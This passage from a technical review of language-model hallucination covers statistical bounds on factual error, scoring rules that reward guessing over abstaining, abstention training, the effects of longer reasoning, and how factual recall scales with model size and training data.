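With a singleton rate of 20%, a perfectly calibrated model and 100 million training examples, the second term subtracts about 0.5 percentage points and the third about 1.5, so the model must be wrong on at least 18.0% of questions. With a million examples, the third term grows to nearly 12 points and the minimum error rate falls to 7.7%. With 10,000 examples, the bound is negative and therefore uninformative. The paper's summary, that a 20% singleton rate means at least 20% hallucination, omits these corrections.

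Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learner that comes close to the bound. It memorizes every birthday it has seen and picks a date at random for everyone else. In the example with 100 million mentions, its error rate is at most 20.1%.

All of this learner's errors are about people it never saw. It makes none about the people it saw once, and these singletons only help to estimate how many people it never saw. A real network will do worse than the bound if it also fails to store or recall a date it read once, or if users ask about obscure people more often than the training text mentions them.

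The singleton rate doesn't explain every kind of made-up fact. Authors publicize their work, so books and articles usually appear in many places, and a model should have seen most references more than once. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that this happens because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database would.

### Random answers at a steady rate

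The learner that picks dates at random makes different errors from try to try, so voting doesn't help. But its error rate hardly varies. Trained again on a different sample of the same size, it would know a different set of people but still be wrong about 20% of the time. The proof relies on the fact that a model's answers can't depend on dates it never saw, so we can treat those dates as if chance assigned them after training. Any answer the model gives about them is then wrong 364 times out of 365.

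This holds whether the model varies its guess or repeats it. Calibration makes a base model spread its guesses over many dates. If later training makes the model more confident, it can give the same date every time, even though it still doesn't know the right one.

More data helps only to the extent that it covers what was missing, and it usually adds new rare facts. Suppose a training set contains 10 million mentions of birthdays, and 2 million people's birthdays appear only once. The developer collects another 10 million mentions from the same sources. About 750,000 of the 2 million people appear again, which leaves 1.25 million with a single mention, and the new text adds another 1.25 million. The singleton rate falls from 20% to 12.5%, but the number of people with a single mention grows to 2.5 million. Adding a different kind of text, such as local obituaries, could raise the rate. The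 model wouldn't get worse at the old questions, but there would be a larger number of obscure people it could be asked about.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with very simple models that learned facts about films by recording which item tends to follow which. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of the models' generated statements that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. They then trained four small neural language models on invented biographies, and again found less hallucination when fewer facts appeared only once.

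They also tested whether a developer could lower the error by giving up calibration, as the formula allows. Near the end of training, they repeated 5% of the examples ten times each. In one small model, T5-Small, hallucination fell by roughly 40%. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, but it would have kept improving without the repetition.

The method reduced hallucination when the models wrote freely and could keep to the people they had seen most, but that option isn't available when a user asks for one particular person's birthday. In the two GPT-2 models, late repetition made hallucination worse, and early repetition reduced it by only 8% to 10%.

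Abstaining is a more useful way to give up calibration. Under the theorem, "I don't know" is a valid response, so a model that always gives it makes no errors. But such a model imitates its training text poorly, because people seldom write about a birthday only to say that they don't know it. Adding more abstentions to the text wouldn't be enough. A calibrated model would abstain on a given question only as often as the writers did, which depends on what they knew, and it would still guess the rest of the time. The model has to learn in post-training to abstain when it lacks the answer itself.

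### Why guessing survives post-training

Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention, so guessing raises the expected score even when the chance of being right is one in 365. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined give no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, grades replies to real users on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" could still score below a fair answer that contains factual errors.

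A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess with a chance p of being right earns on average

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only if p is greater than L/(1 + L). Call this threshold t. Solving for the penalty gives

L = t/(1 − t)

Penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points therefore correspond to thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90%. A penalty of 1 gives the net score that AA-Omniscience uses.

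Blind guesses are the easiest to discourage. If a model can detect that it is guessing a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point for a wrong answer makes guessing score worse on average than abstaining. Large penalties also suppress answers that are probably right. At a penalty of 9 points, a model with 80% confidence in its answer should abstain, and over many such questions it withholds four right answers for each wrong one.

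The right penalty for a wrong answer depends on the use, since a wrong figure for the load an elevator can carry is more dangerous than an invented meaning for an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open-rubric" evaluation, in which each question includes the rules for scoring errors and abstentions. The model can then guess freely on a quiz and abstain more often when errors are more serious. In their experiment they expressed the penalty as partial credit for abstaining, which gives the same incentive. If an abstention earns 75% of a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, a model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

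### Four models under open and closed rubrics

The experiment used the ask-twice check from the first section, in which a model abstains if its two answers disagree. Kalai and colleagues wanted to know whether a developer who watched the scores would adopt it. Each cell of the table gives the score without the check, then the score with it, in points per 100 SimpleQA questions.

| Rule in the prompt, and score | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Grok 4 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
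|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, accuracy | 71 → 61 | 49 → 42 | 49 → 36 | 37 → 34 |
| No rule, right minus wrong | 43 → 52 | 5 → 28 | 2 → 21 | 7 → 14 |
| Always guess, accuracy | 71 → 73 | 50 → 51 | 49 → 51 | 46 → 47 |
| Penalty of 1, right minus wrong | 46 → 55 | 18 → 30 | 22 → 26 | 14 → 17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy when the prompt had no rule, so a developer who cared about accuracy would reject it. When the prompt included a rule, the check improved all the scores, partly because the method changed. Abstaining made no sense when the prompt told the models always to guess, so the researchers had each model choose the better of its two answers instead.

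The first two rows also give evidence about the kind of errors these models made. The difference between the rows is the number of wrong answers, which the check cut from 28 to 9 per 100 questions for Gemini, from 44 to 14 for GPT-5, from 47 to 15 for Grok and from 30 to 20 for Claude. A second try therefore failed to confirm about two thirds of the wrong answers from the first three models, but only about one third of Claude's. Claude abstained on a third of the questions before any check, so it may already have withheld many of its least stable guesses.

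Most of the wrong answers from three leading models of late 2025 changed when the question was asked again. But asking twice can't distinguish an error a model always makes from one it usually makes, and each model judged whether its own answers were consistent.

In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but they still answered too often. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by leaving every question blank. Abstentions can also affect which model looks more accurate. GPT-5-mini, which normally abstained on 63% of the questions, overtook o4-mini in accuracy when the prompt told both to guess, although only about 9% of its extra attempts were right.

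### Do models follow a stated threshold?

Smaller open models respond much less to the threshold in the prompt. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'", the rate rose to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point. Without it, the models abstained slightly less at the higher threshold.

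The 91% abstention rate reflected these models' reaction to being offered a phrase, not caution about the stakes. One version also made inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, such as declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a stricter one. Models with up to 32 billion parameters did little better, with changes of between −0.6 and +4.8 points when the threshold rose from 50% to 90%.

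To follow a threshold, a model has to estimate its chance of being right and compare that estimate with the threshold. Moon tested the second step by supplying the probability in the prompt. Even then, most of the smaller models barely responded to the threshold. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did take the threshold into account when given the probability, but it hardly affected how often they abstained on their own answers.

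Results for commercial models are mixed. As Moon summarizes it, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found that large models abstained more at higher confidence thresholds but often didn't follow those thresholds. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when it needed to be only 10% sure. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used prompts that stated a penalty for wrong answers, and found that abstention rates barely changed as the penalty grew.

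A program outside the model can enforce the threshold instead. Moon had the models answer every question, asked them separately whether each answer was correct, and converted their replies into probabilities using questions with known answers. The program then showed only the answers whose probability was above the threshold. At a 50% threshold, it showed 46% of the answers, and 71% of those were right. But when Moon fitted the conversion on TriviaQA and used it on PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, the results at a 75% threshold were worse than abstaining every time.

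### Training models to abstain

The habit of answering is systematic, even when the answers are random, and developers can change it. In the version after Gemini 3 Pro, abstentions and partial answers replaced nearly half of the wrong answers, as described in the third section. By contrast, Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5.1 model abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions without search. It gives more right answers and more wrong ones, and its net score is slightly lower.

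Making a model abstain more is easier than making it abstain on the right questions. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B by reinforcement learning, in which the model tried answers and received a score for each. The score followed the logic of Kalai and colleagues, with a penalty that depended on a stated threshold. Four versions of the training brought no consistent gain. Each run used only 504 questions, so a large developer might get better results.

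Terven and colleagues had more success with a separate component that learned to recognize the model's wrong answers. Compared with a simpler filter based on the model's own confidence, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23% to 14.5%. On NQ-Open, a second set of questions, it beat the filter but scored worse than it would have by abstaining every time.

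Moon's attempt shows that the learned behaviour can be superficial. After training with thresholds of 50% and 90%, the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo 3 answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, where it should have answered more. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 90% when Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" to the prompt. A second version, trained on four thresholds, did answer less as the threshold rose, but the same instruction made it answer questions it would otherwise have declined.

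These failures suggest that incentives alone don't explain hallucination. Kalai and colleagues prove that accuracy scores reward guessing, but they didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure how much guessing those scores cause. Even with a scoring rule that removes this reward, a model must still learn to recognize when it is guessing, and what it learns on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

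### Longer thinking and the willingness to answer

Users can often choose how long a model reasons before it answers. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) measured how longer reasoning affects factual answers. It tested 14 models on 800 SimpleQA questions and the 824 questions in FRAMES. FRAMES questions often require combining several facts, for example to identify the Pink Floyd album released in the year Pablo Picasso died. The models could not search, and most prompts told them to answer only if they were sure.

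Longer reasoning didn't reliably raise accuracy. The o4-mini model wrote more than eight times as much at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy hardly changed. The clearest exceptions were two Gemini 2.5 models, which had often reached their length limit before finishing their reasoning at the lowest setting.

The share of wrong answers changed much more, and it usually rose. On SimpleQA, it was 9 percentage points higher with the longest reasoning than with the shortest for GPT-5, 12 points higher for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. It fell on both tests for only two models, Grok-3 mini and a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

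Zhao and colleagues then compared each model's responses with its responses to the same questions on the shorter thinking setting. For gpt-oss-20b, 95% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had previously declined. Where wrong answers disappeared, abstentions mostly replaced them. When Grok-3 mini stopped giving a wrong answer, it abstained 93% of the time and answered correctly only 7% of the time. Thinking longer mainly changed how often the models attempted an answer and had little effect on their knowledge.

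Longer reasoning can turn a scattered set of candidate answers into one confident error. For example, gpt-oss-20b was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of the AAAI, an association of AI researchers. With little reasoning, it considered several years between 2011 and 2014 and answered that it didn't know. With more, it considered other years, settled on 2005 and made up support for it, including an entry on Mylopoulos's CV. It then answered 2005, which was wrong. On SimpleQA as a whole, the model's eventual wrong answer first appeared 46% of the way through short reasoning and 17% of the way through long reasoning, so much of the additional text came after the model had already produced a wrong answer.

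Turning reasoning on had a larger effect than extending it. GPT-5's accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 20% to 41%, probably because reasoning helped it recall facts. For Qwen3-8B, the main change was again in how often it answered. Its accuracy stayed below 4%, while its wrong answers fell from 77% of the questions to 30%. When the researchers removed the instruction to answer only if sure, more than 90% of its answers were wrong.

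Zhao and colleagues also had five models answer each question 15 times and took the most common reply. Accuracy rose by four percentage points at most, but wrong answers became less frequent for every model, by 8 points for GPT-5 mini and more than 15 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Abstentions replaced most of them. This is expected if errors are scattered and "I don't know" is among the possible replies. If a model abstains on four tries out of 15 and gives 11 different years on the others, abstention is the most common reply. Voting can therefore remove a guess even when the model doesn't know the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 44% of the corrected cases ended in the right answer, so many of its errors had been lapses.

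The team also proved a limit on what reasoning and voting can do. Both only process what is in the trained model, so they can't add information about the answer. If a question has m equally likely answers and the model holds I units of information about the right one, then

error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2)/log m

For a birthday the model never saw, I is zero and m is 365, which gives an error rate of at least 88%. A blind guess would actually be wrong 99.7% of the time, so the bound is loose, but it shows that no amount of thinking will recover such a date. This limit doesn't apply to facts that the model has stored but fails to produce.

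Studies from 2026 agree that reasoning has mixed effects on hallucination, but they disagree about the effect of longer reasoning. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) compared the same models with and without reasoning, and found that reasoning recovered some missed answers but overturned some correct ones. *PhantomBench* (2026) found more hallucination in reasoning models than in others, yet gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one, the opposite of what the work of Zhao's group would suggest. In *HalluWorld* (2026), where the prompt supplied the facts, reasoning cut Claude Opus 4.6's errors from 3.7% to 1.7% when it reported what it had been shown, but raised them from 20% to 25% when it had to work out what would happen next.

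For frontier models, extra reasoning now seems to make little difference once the reasoning is already long. On Artificial Analysis's current AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Claude Fable 5.2 gets 77% of questions right on its high setting and 79% on its maximum, with 12% or 13% wrong on both.

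## How factual recall grows with model size and training data

A model can only guess at a fact that is missing from its training text, but it also gets many facts wrong that the text contains. The fact may have appeared too few times, or the model may be too small to store it. Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, found evidence for both explanations. Models answered a question correctly more often when more training documents mentioned its subject (summarized in Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026, *Predictable Confabulations*). Within the BLOOM family of models, accuracy on rare facts rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of the number of parameters (reported in Li, 2026, *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*).

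Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit settles a choice between two equally likely options. A birthday takes about 8.5 bits, because 2^8.5 is roughly 365. Li cites two estimates of how much a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2025) trained models on invented facts and found about 2 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues (2025) found about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-type models.

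At 2 bits per parameter, storing a birthday takes little more than four parameters, so a model with 8 billion parameters could in principle hold nearly 2 billion birthdays. Real models hold far fewer, because their weights also have to encode grammar and reasoning, and because most rare facts appear only a few times in training. Lu and colleagues (2024) estimated that memorizing all of Wikidata, a public database of facts, would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

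If capacity is proportional to size, a model ten times larger can hold ten times as many facts. Its accuracy rises less than tenfold because the additional facts are rarer than those the smaller model holds. Suppose a test has the same number of questions at each level of rarity, and each level contains ten times as many facts as the one before. Each tenfold increase in size then lets a model answer the questions at about one more level, which raises its accuracy by about the same number of percentage points each time.

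### Seven tiers of obscurity

Li built a test from 1,400 questions whose answers a model can't work out by reasoning. GPT-5 wrote about 400 of them, but most of those were easy, whatever difficulty Li requested. The harder questions come from Wikidata and databases of computer scientists. A typical question about a scientist asks for the person's field and one paper, system, institution or co-author.

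Li sorted the questions into seven tiers of 200 according to which of six "landmark" models answered them correctly. The landmarks range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question went into the third tier, for example, if the third landmark answered it correctly and the second did not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the landmarks could answer. Li later removed 89 ambiguous or faulty questions, mostly from the harder tiers.

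The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly by four open models, none of which was a landmark. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in parameters across all the open models Li used for the fit.

| Tier and example | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | DeepSeek-V3 (671B) | Gain per tenfold, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: capital of Norway | 87 | 97 | 99 | 99 | 7 |
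| 2: composer of the *Enigma Variations* | 60 | 96 | 99 | 99 | 14 |
| 3: year Hunan Normal University was founded | 13 | 51 | 81 | 96 | 28 |
| 4: year Lawrence Heritage State Park was founded | 5 | 26 | 57 | 89 | 30 |
| 5: year the town of Eliot, Maine, was founded | 0 | 3 | 22 | 64 | 22 |
| 6: year the Museu da Misericórdia was founded | 0 | 1 | 5 | 23 | 8 |
| 7: country where Tadekho Hill lies | 0 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

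In a fit to 93 open models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, accuracy averaged over the tiers rose by 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, a ten-point gain requires about 4.3 times as many parameters. Size accounts for 91% of the variation in the models' scores.

Release date made little difference to factual accuracy among models of the same size. Li compared 100 open models released from September 2023 to June 2026 and found that, at a fixed size, accuracy rose by 0.13 points a month, which is not significantly different from zero. The confidence interval extends to 0.33 points a month, so the data are consistent with a gain of up to about 4 points a year. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science that depends more on reasoning, models of a given size gained about 2 points a month. Developers have found ways to make small models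 reason better, but a small model from 2026 seems to recall few more facts than one of the same size from 2023.

### Why the line is straight

No single tier follows a straight line. In the table, the first two are nearly complete at 8 billion parameters, the third and fourth climb steeply between 1 billion and 671 billion, and the last has hardly begun. Li describes each tier with an S-shaped curve:

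accuracy = L / (1 + e^(−k(log N − m)))

where N is the number of parameters, L is the highest accuracy the tier can reach, k sets how steep the curve is, and m is the value of log N at which accuracy reaches half of L.

The average of several such curves is almost straight if one starts to climb as another levels off. Suppose there are seven tiers, each with a midpoint ten times the previous one, and that L is 100% and k is 3 with base-10 logarithms. A single tier then gains 75 percentage points per tenfold increase in model size at its steepest, but less than 1 point per tenfold increase when the model is a hundred times larger or smaller than the midpoint. The average of all seven gains between 13.8 and 14.8 points per tenfold increase throughout the middle of the range. A plot of the average would therefore show nearly steady growth, even though each tier's curve starts flat, rises and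 then levels off.

The straight line therefore doesn't show whether factual error has a floor, as defined by the formula in the second section. A tester could postpone the levelling-off by adding an eighth tier of even more obscure facts, or bring it forward by dropping the last three tiers.

Li's way of sorting the questions also determines much of the slope. By construction, the smallest landmark model answers only the first tier, about 14% of the test. The fifth landmark, with about a trillion parameters, answers five of the seven tiers, or 71%. A line through those two results rises by 17 percentage points per tenfold increase in size, close to the 15.9 Li measured across all models.

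A filter also improves the fit. Li dropped any question that a smaller landmark answered correctly and a larger one got wrong, about 15% of the candidates, because such questions are often ambiguous or have a faulty answer key. But the filter would also remove questions on which larger models really do worse, for instance because they have learned a popular falsehood more thoroughly. The filtered test therefore can't show how common those questions are.

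These choices don't explain the whole result. The landmarks fixed the tiers, but they didn't force the other 88 models in the fit to fall near the line, and most did. When Li left out each model in turn and predicted its size from its accuracy, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. SimpleQA provides a check that doesn't depend on the landmarks. Across the ten open models with developer-published SimpleQA scores, size explained 90% of the variation, and scores at a fixed size again barely improved over time. This sample is small, and developers choose which scores to publish.

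### What the test can't measure

Li's first version of the paper drew attention because it estimated the secret sizes of commercial models from their accuracy. Sturb and LawrenceC reran the analysis in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes* (2026) and found two serious faults. The code raised negative tier scores to zero, contrary to the paper's description, and about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Among questions about scientists, 25% had these problems, mostly because several researchers shared a name. Correcting both faults cut the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to 1.5 trillion.

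Li replied that an AI agent had produced the paper and its code in about four days, and agreed that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models. The current version of the paper no longer penalizes wrong answers, so the treatment of negative scores no longer matters. It estimates GPT-5.5's size at 1.5 to 15 trillion parameters.

The flat trend over time was much more robust. Sturb and LawrenceC allowed for differences between developers and between model families, removed the open landmarks, and tried both scoring methods. In every version, the change at a fixed size was at most 0.4 points a month in either direction.

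Like FACTS Parametric, Li's test counts abstentions as errors, so it can understate what a cautious model knows. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 73.5%, but the later Opus 4.8 scored only 61.9%, a drop Li attributes mainly to more frequent refusals rather than lost knowledge. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, but the fitted line estimates only 181 billion from its score without reasoning. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model is small.

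Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters (the "active" ones) for each token. Li found that the total number of parameters predicted these models' accuracy better than the number of active parameters did, with an R² of 0.67 against 0.41. This suggests that facts are spread over all the experts. Sturb and LawrenceC point out that the gap is partly an artefact, because the number of active parameters varies much less between these models than the total does, which lowers its R².

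### Size and topic together

Li's tiers rank facts by which models know them, so they can't isolate the effect of the amount of training text. Smith and colleagues put model size and the amount of training text into one formula. They asked each model for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change, with about 1.2 million published works, to preventing school dropout in rural areas, with 32. Their main analysis covers 3,661 references from 16 Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters.

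A program called SourceVerify compared the title, authors, year and other details of every reference with public databases. One of the researchers co-founded the company behind it, so the others checked it against human judgments. It agreed with the reviewers on 94% of ratings and never passed an invented reference as real. Another model judged whether the work was relevant to the topic. Multiplying the two results gives a quality score from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a real paper cited with the wrong year.

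The fitted formula is

quality = σ(1.48 × log₁₀P + 0.46 × log₁₀S − 5.19)

where P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of published works on the topic, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. These are the values it predicts for three sizes of model and two sizes of literature:

| Parameters | 1,000 works on the topic | 1 million works on the topic |
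|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 70 billion | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| 405 billion | 0.51 | 0.81 |

An 8-billion-parameter model does about as well on the larger topic as a 70-billion-parameter model does on the smaller one. In general, having ten times as much literature on a topic helps about as much as doubling the number of parameters.

Straight lines fitted to the same data give a simpler estimate of the increase in parameters or published works that goes with a ten-point (0.1) gain in quality. Within the Llama family, quality rose by 0.224 for each tenfold increase in parameters, so a ten-point gain takes 10^(0.1/0.224), or about 2.8 times as many parameters. Across all the families, quality rose by 0.080 for each tenfold increase in published works, so the same gain corresponds to 10^(0.1/0.080), or about 18 times as many works. Both figures are averages that include flat stretches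 of the curve. At the curve's steepest point, where quality is 0.5, the S-shaped formula gives 1.9 times the parameters or 7.4 times the works.

Models need many more parameters to recall facts about rare topics than about common ones. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model tested, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout. Smith and colleagues estimate that scoring 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters, some 30 times as many as DeepSeek V4 Pro has. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion. Both estimates are so far outside the range of the fitted models that they indicate only that a model would have to be far larger.

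Model size alone explains 42% of the variation in quality, and adding topic raises this to 60% (R² = 0.60). Much of the rest comes from differences in training that the formula leaves out. Two models of the same size differed by as much as 0.23 in quality.

### Why more papers isn't the same as more training

The 18-fold figure comes from comparing topics, not from adding text to a training set. Climate change has more papers than rural school dropout, but it also has more famous papers, news coverage and textbooks. As with birthdays, new text tends to bring new facts. Eighteen times as many papers on school dropout would give a model many more papers to learn, but would not necessarily make it much better at recalling any one of them.

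The task also left open which papers the models recalled. A model asked for ten references on climate change can list the ten that appeared most often in its training data, but a model asked for the year of a particular paper has to recall that paper. Correct references from larger models did tend to be less famous, with a median of 806 citations for the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, compared with 2,419 for the 8B version.

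Li's results suggest that mentions of the specific fact matter more for recall than the fame of its subject. For prominent places and institutions, the models gave the right name 73% of the time but the right founding year only 47% of the time. For obscure ones, the figures were 30% and 26%. Any text about a famous bridge is likely to name it, but few say when it opened. Li also found that founding years were easier to recall for journals than their prominence would suggest, and harder for towns, since a town's founding date usually appears only in an account of its history.

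Researchers have to control how often each fact appears to measure the effect of extra text, as Miao and Kearns did with their small models. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't establish cause, but they propose a mechanism that would produce such a curve. In their account, a network represents more concepts than it has independent dimensions, so the concepts overlap and interfere with each other. Concepts mentioned more often have a stronger signal, and larger networks have less interference. A model recalls a fact correctly when the fact's signal is stronger than the interference, so it may contain a trace of a fact that is too weak to produce the answer. The data fit the curve, but they don't rule out other mechanisms that would produce a similar one.

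The smallest models repeated parts of their errors rather than guessing at random. Of nine political science references from Llama 3.2 1B, eight were to the same book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Qwen3 8B cited an author called Smith on all 24 topics. These models could recall little, so they reused a few familiar names and titles while the other details changed. As parameter counts increased, models went from inventing references to citing real papers with some wrong details, and then to giving correct references.

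### Facts that a model has stored but can't recall

A wrong answer on either test could mean that the weights don't contain the fact, or that they contain it but the model fails to recall it for that question. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In its example of the second case, a model answers correctly when asked where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not when asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

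The test for whether a model had encoded a fact, meaning stored it in its weights, gave the model the original Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer appears. In one version the model continued the sentence, and in the other it answered a question about it. The passage helps because it resembles what the model read in training. A model passed if more than half of its gradable answers were right on either version.

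To test recall, the team removed the passage and asked four questions about each fact. Two followed the order of the text, such as which bassist formed the band Love and Money with three former members of Friends Again. The other two were reversed, giving the bassist's name, Bobby Paterson, and asking for the band. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered each of the four questions correctly more than half the time. The team tested 13 models, collecting eight answers to each question both with and without reasoning, which they call thinking. They measured encoding only without thinking, so that models couldn't deduce the answer.

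GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 25% to 33% without thinking, and still failed to recall 11% to 12% with thinking. Most of their errors on these facts came from failed recall.

The comparison somewhat overstates the gap, because passing one test out of two is much easier than passing four out of four. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the six tests would count as having encoded 99% of the facts but knowing only 66%, although no test was harder than another. Real results on the same fact are far from independent, which makes this effect smaller. A gap also remains without the reversed questions. On direct questions alone, GPT-5 recalled 83% of the facts it had encoded.

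The passage could also help a model guess an answer it hasn't stored, although the team tried to exclude guessable answers. The smallest model, Gemma 3 1B, failed to encode 85% of the facts, so a weak model couldn't guess most answers from the passages. A stronger one might infer more from the same text.

### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failures were more common for facts from little-read pages. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most popular fifth of pages and 94.5% of those from the least popular fifth. Without thinking, it recalled 85% of the encoded facts from the popular pages but only 63% of those from the unpopular ones. Its poor performance on rare facts was therefore largely due to failure to recall facts it had encoded, whereas earlier work had mostly attributed poor performance on such facts to limited capacity.

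Recall also depended on the direction of the question. Berglund and colleagues (2024) showed that a model trained on "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B, which they called the reversal curse. In the new study, GPT-5 recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question was direct and 74% when it was reversed. When given four options to choose from, however, the models did no worse on reversed questions. Calderon and colleagues conclude that models learn the link in both directions but have trouble producing the answer when the question is reversed.

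Another possible explanation is that when "Love and Money" is among the options, a model can start from the band's name and recall its bassist, which is the direction it learned. Success at multiple choice would then show that the fact is stored in the weights, but not that the model can recall it in both directions. Under either explanation, training on more copies of the same sentence would help little, but training on text that states the fact in the other order might help.

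The models did about as well on natural phrasings as on ones that closely followed Wikipedia, with no measurable average difference across 104 comparisons. This is consistent with Kim and colleagues' finding that rewording often changes an answer, because gains and losses can cancel out in an average.

With thinking, models trained to reason recalled 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. They got at most 20% of the facts they hadn't encoded. Thinking helped most where recall was weakest. For GPT-5, it shrank the gap between direct and reversed questions from 9 points to 2. The models also became more consistently correct, so the gain didn't come from trying more varied answers and sometimes hitting the right one.

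Li found a much smaller benefit from thinking, an average of 2.3 points across 30 pairs of models. Differences between the tests could explain this. Thinking helped most in Li's third and fourth tiers. Nearly every model already knew the facts in the first two tiers, and thinking gave no benefit in the seventh, where the models had probably not stored the answers. Some of Li's comparisons may also not have switched reasoning off completely. GPT-5 gained less than one point from thinking on Li's questions, but its accuracy on SimpleQA doubled when Zhao and colleagues turned reasoning on.

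### Which errors more scale would remove

Li's results suggest that models run out of stored facts, while those of Calderon and colleagues suggest that the best models have stored nearly everything. These findings are compatible because the two studies' questions differ in difficulty. Both studies tested Gemma 3 models with 1 billion and 27 billion parameters. Of the Wikipedia facts, 85% were encoding failures for the smaller model and 23% for the larger. The smaller model missed 52% of the questions in Li's second tier and 91% in the third, while the larger missed 2% and 36%. The Wikipedia facts therefore seem roughly as hard as Li's second and third tiers, or somewhat harder, since the encoding test gave the models a helpful passage. Leading models answer nearly all the questions in those two tiers. GPT-5 got 99% of the third tier right, but only 44% of the sixth and 17% of the seventh.

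Most of the misses in the last tier probably involve facts the models never stored. The evidence is indirect because Li asked each question without a passage, so a fact that a model can't access looks the same as one it doesn't have. Giving models the encoding test on the sixth and seventh tiers would show how much of the remaining error comes from facts they never stored.

Larger models have fewer storage failures when the fact is in the training text. In the Gemma 3 family, going from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters removed nearly three quarters of these failures. Each percentage point of improvement takes a moderate number of extra parameters for moderately rare facts, and far more for the rarest.

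The effect of size on recall is less clear. Recall failures made up a larger share of errors in larger Gemma models, and affected as many as 40% of all facts when the models answered without thinking. This doesn't mean that larger models are worse at recall. A model can only fail to recall a fact it has stored, so storing more facts gives it more opportunities to fail.

Recall failures are systematic in that they occur predictably on rare facts and reversed questions. Taking a vote among repeated answers would not usually correct them, because the model answered at least one of the four questions correctly on no more than half of the graded tries. But the team graded answers only as right or wrong and did not check whether the wrong answers matched, so the errors could be fixed or scattered. As with rewording, how much of such an error counts as bias depends on whether the test includes questions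 in one direction or both.

Calderon and colleagues expect future progress to come from better use of what models have already stored, for instance through post-training. But in Li's data, newer open models answered hardly any more questions than older ones of the same size, which suggests that better post-training did not make recall much easier between 2023 and 2026. More frequent refusals could have hidden some of the improvement. The leading commercial models improved quickly on AA-Omniscience over part of that period, but their developers don't publish their sizes, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from storing more facts and how much from recalling them better.

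## False answers learned from data and shared between models

Better storage and recall help only when the training text gives the right answer. If much of the text repeats a myth, a model that learns the text well also learns the myth. Such falsehoods are the clearest candidates for errors that persist with scaling. The oldest evidence comes from asking models about common misconceptions.

### A test built from misconceptions

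*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a mistaken belief. The questions cover 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, answered that you may develop arthritis when asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot.

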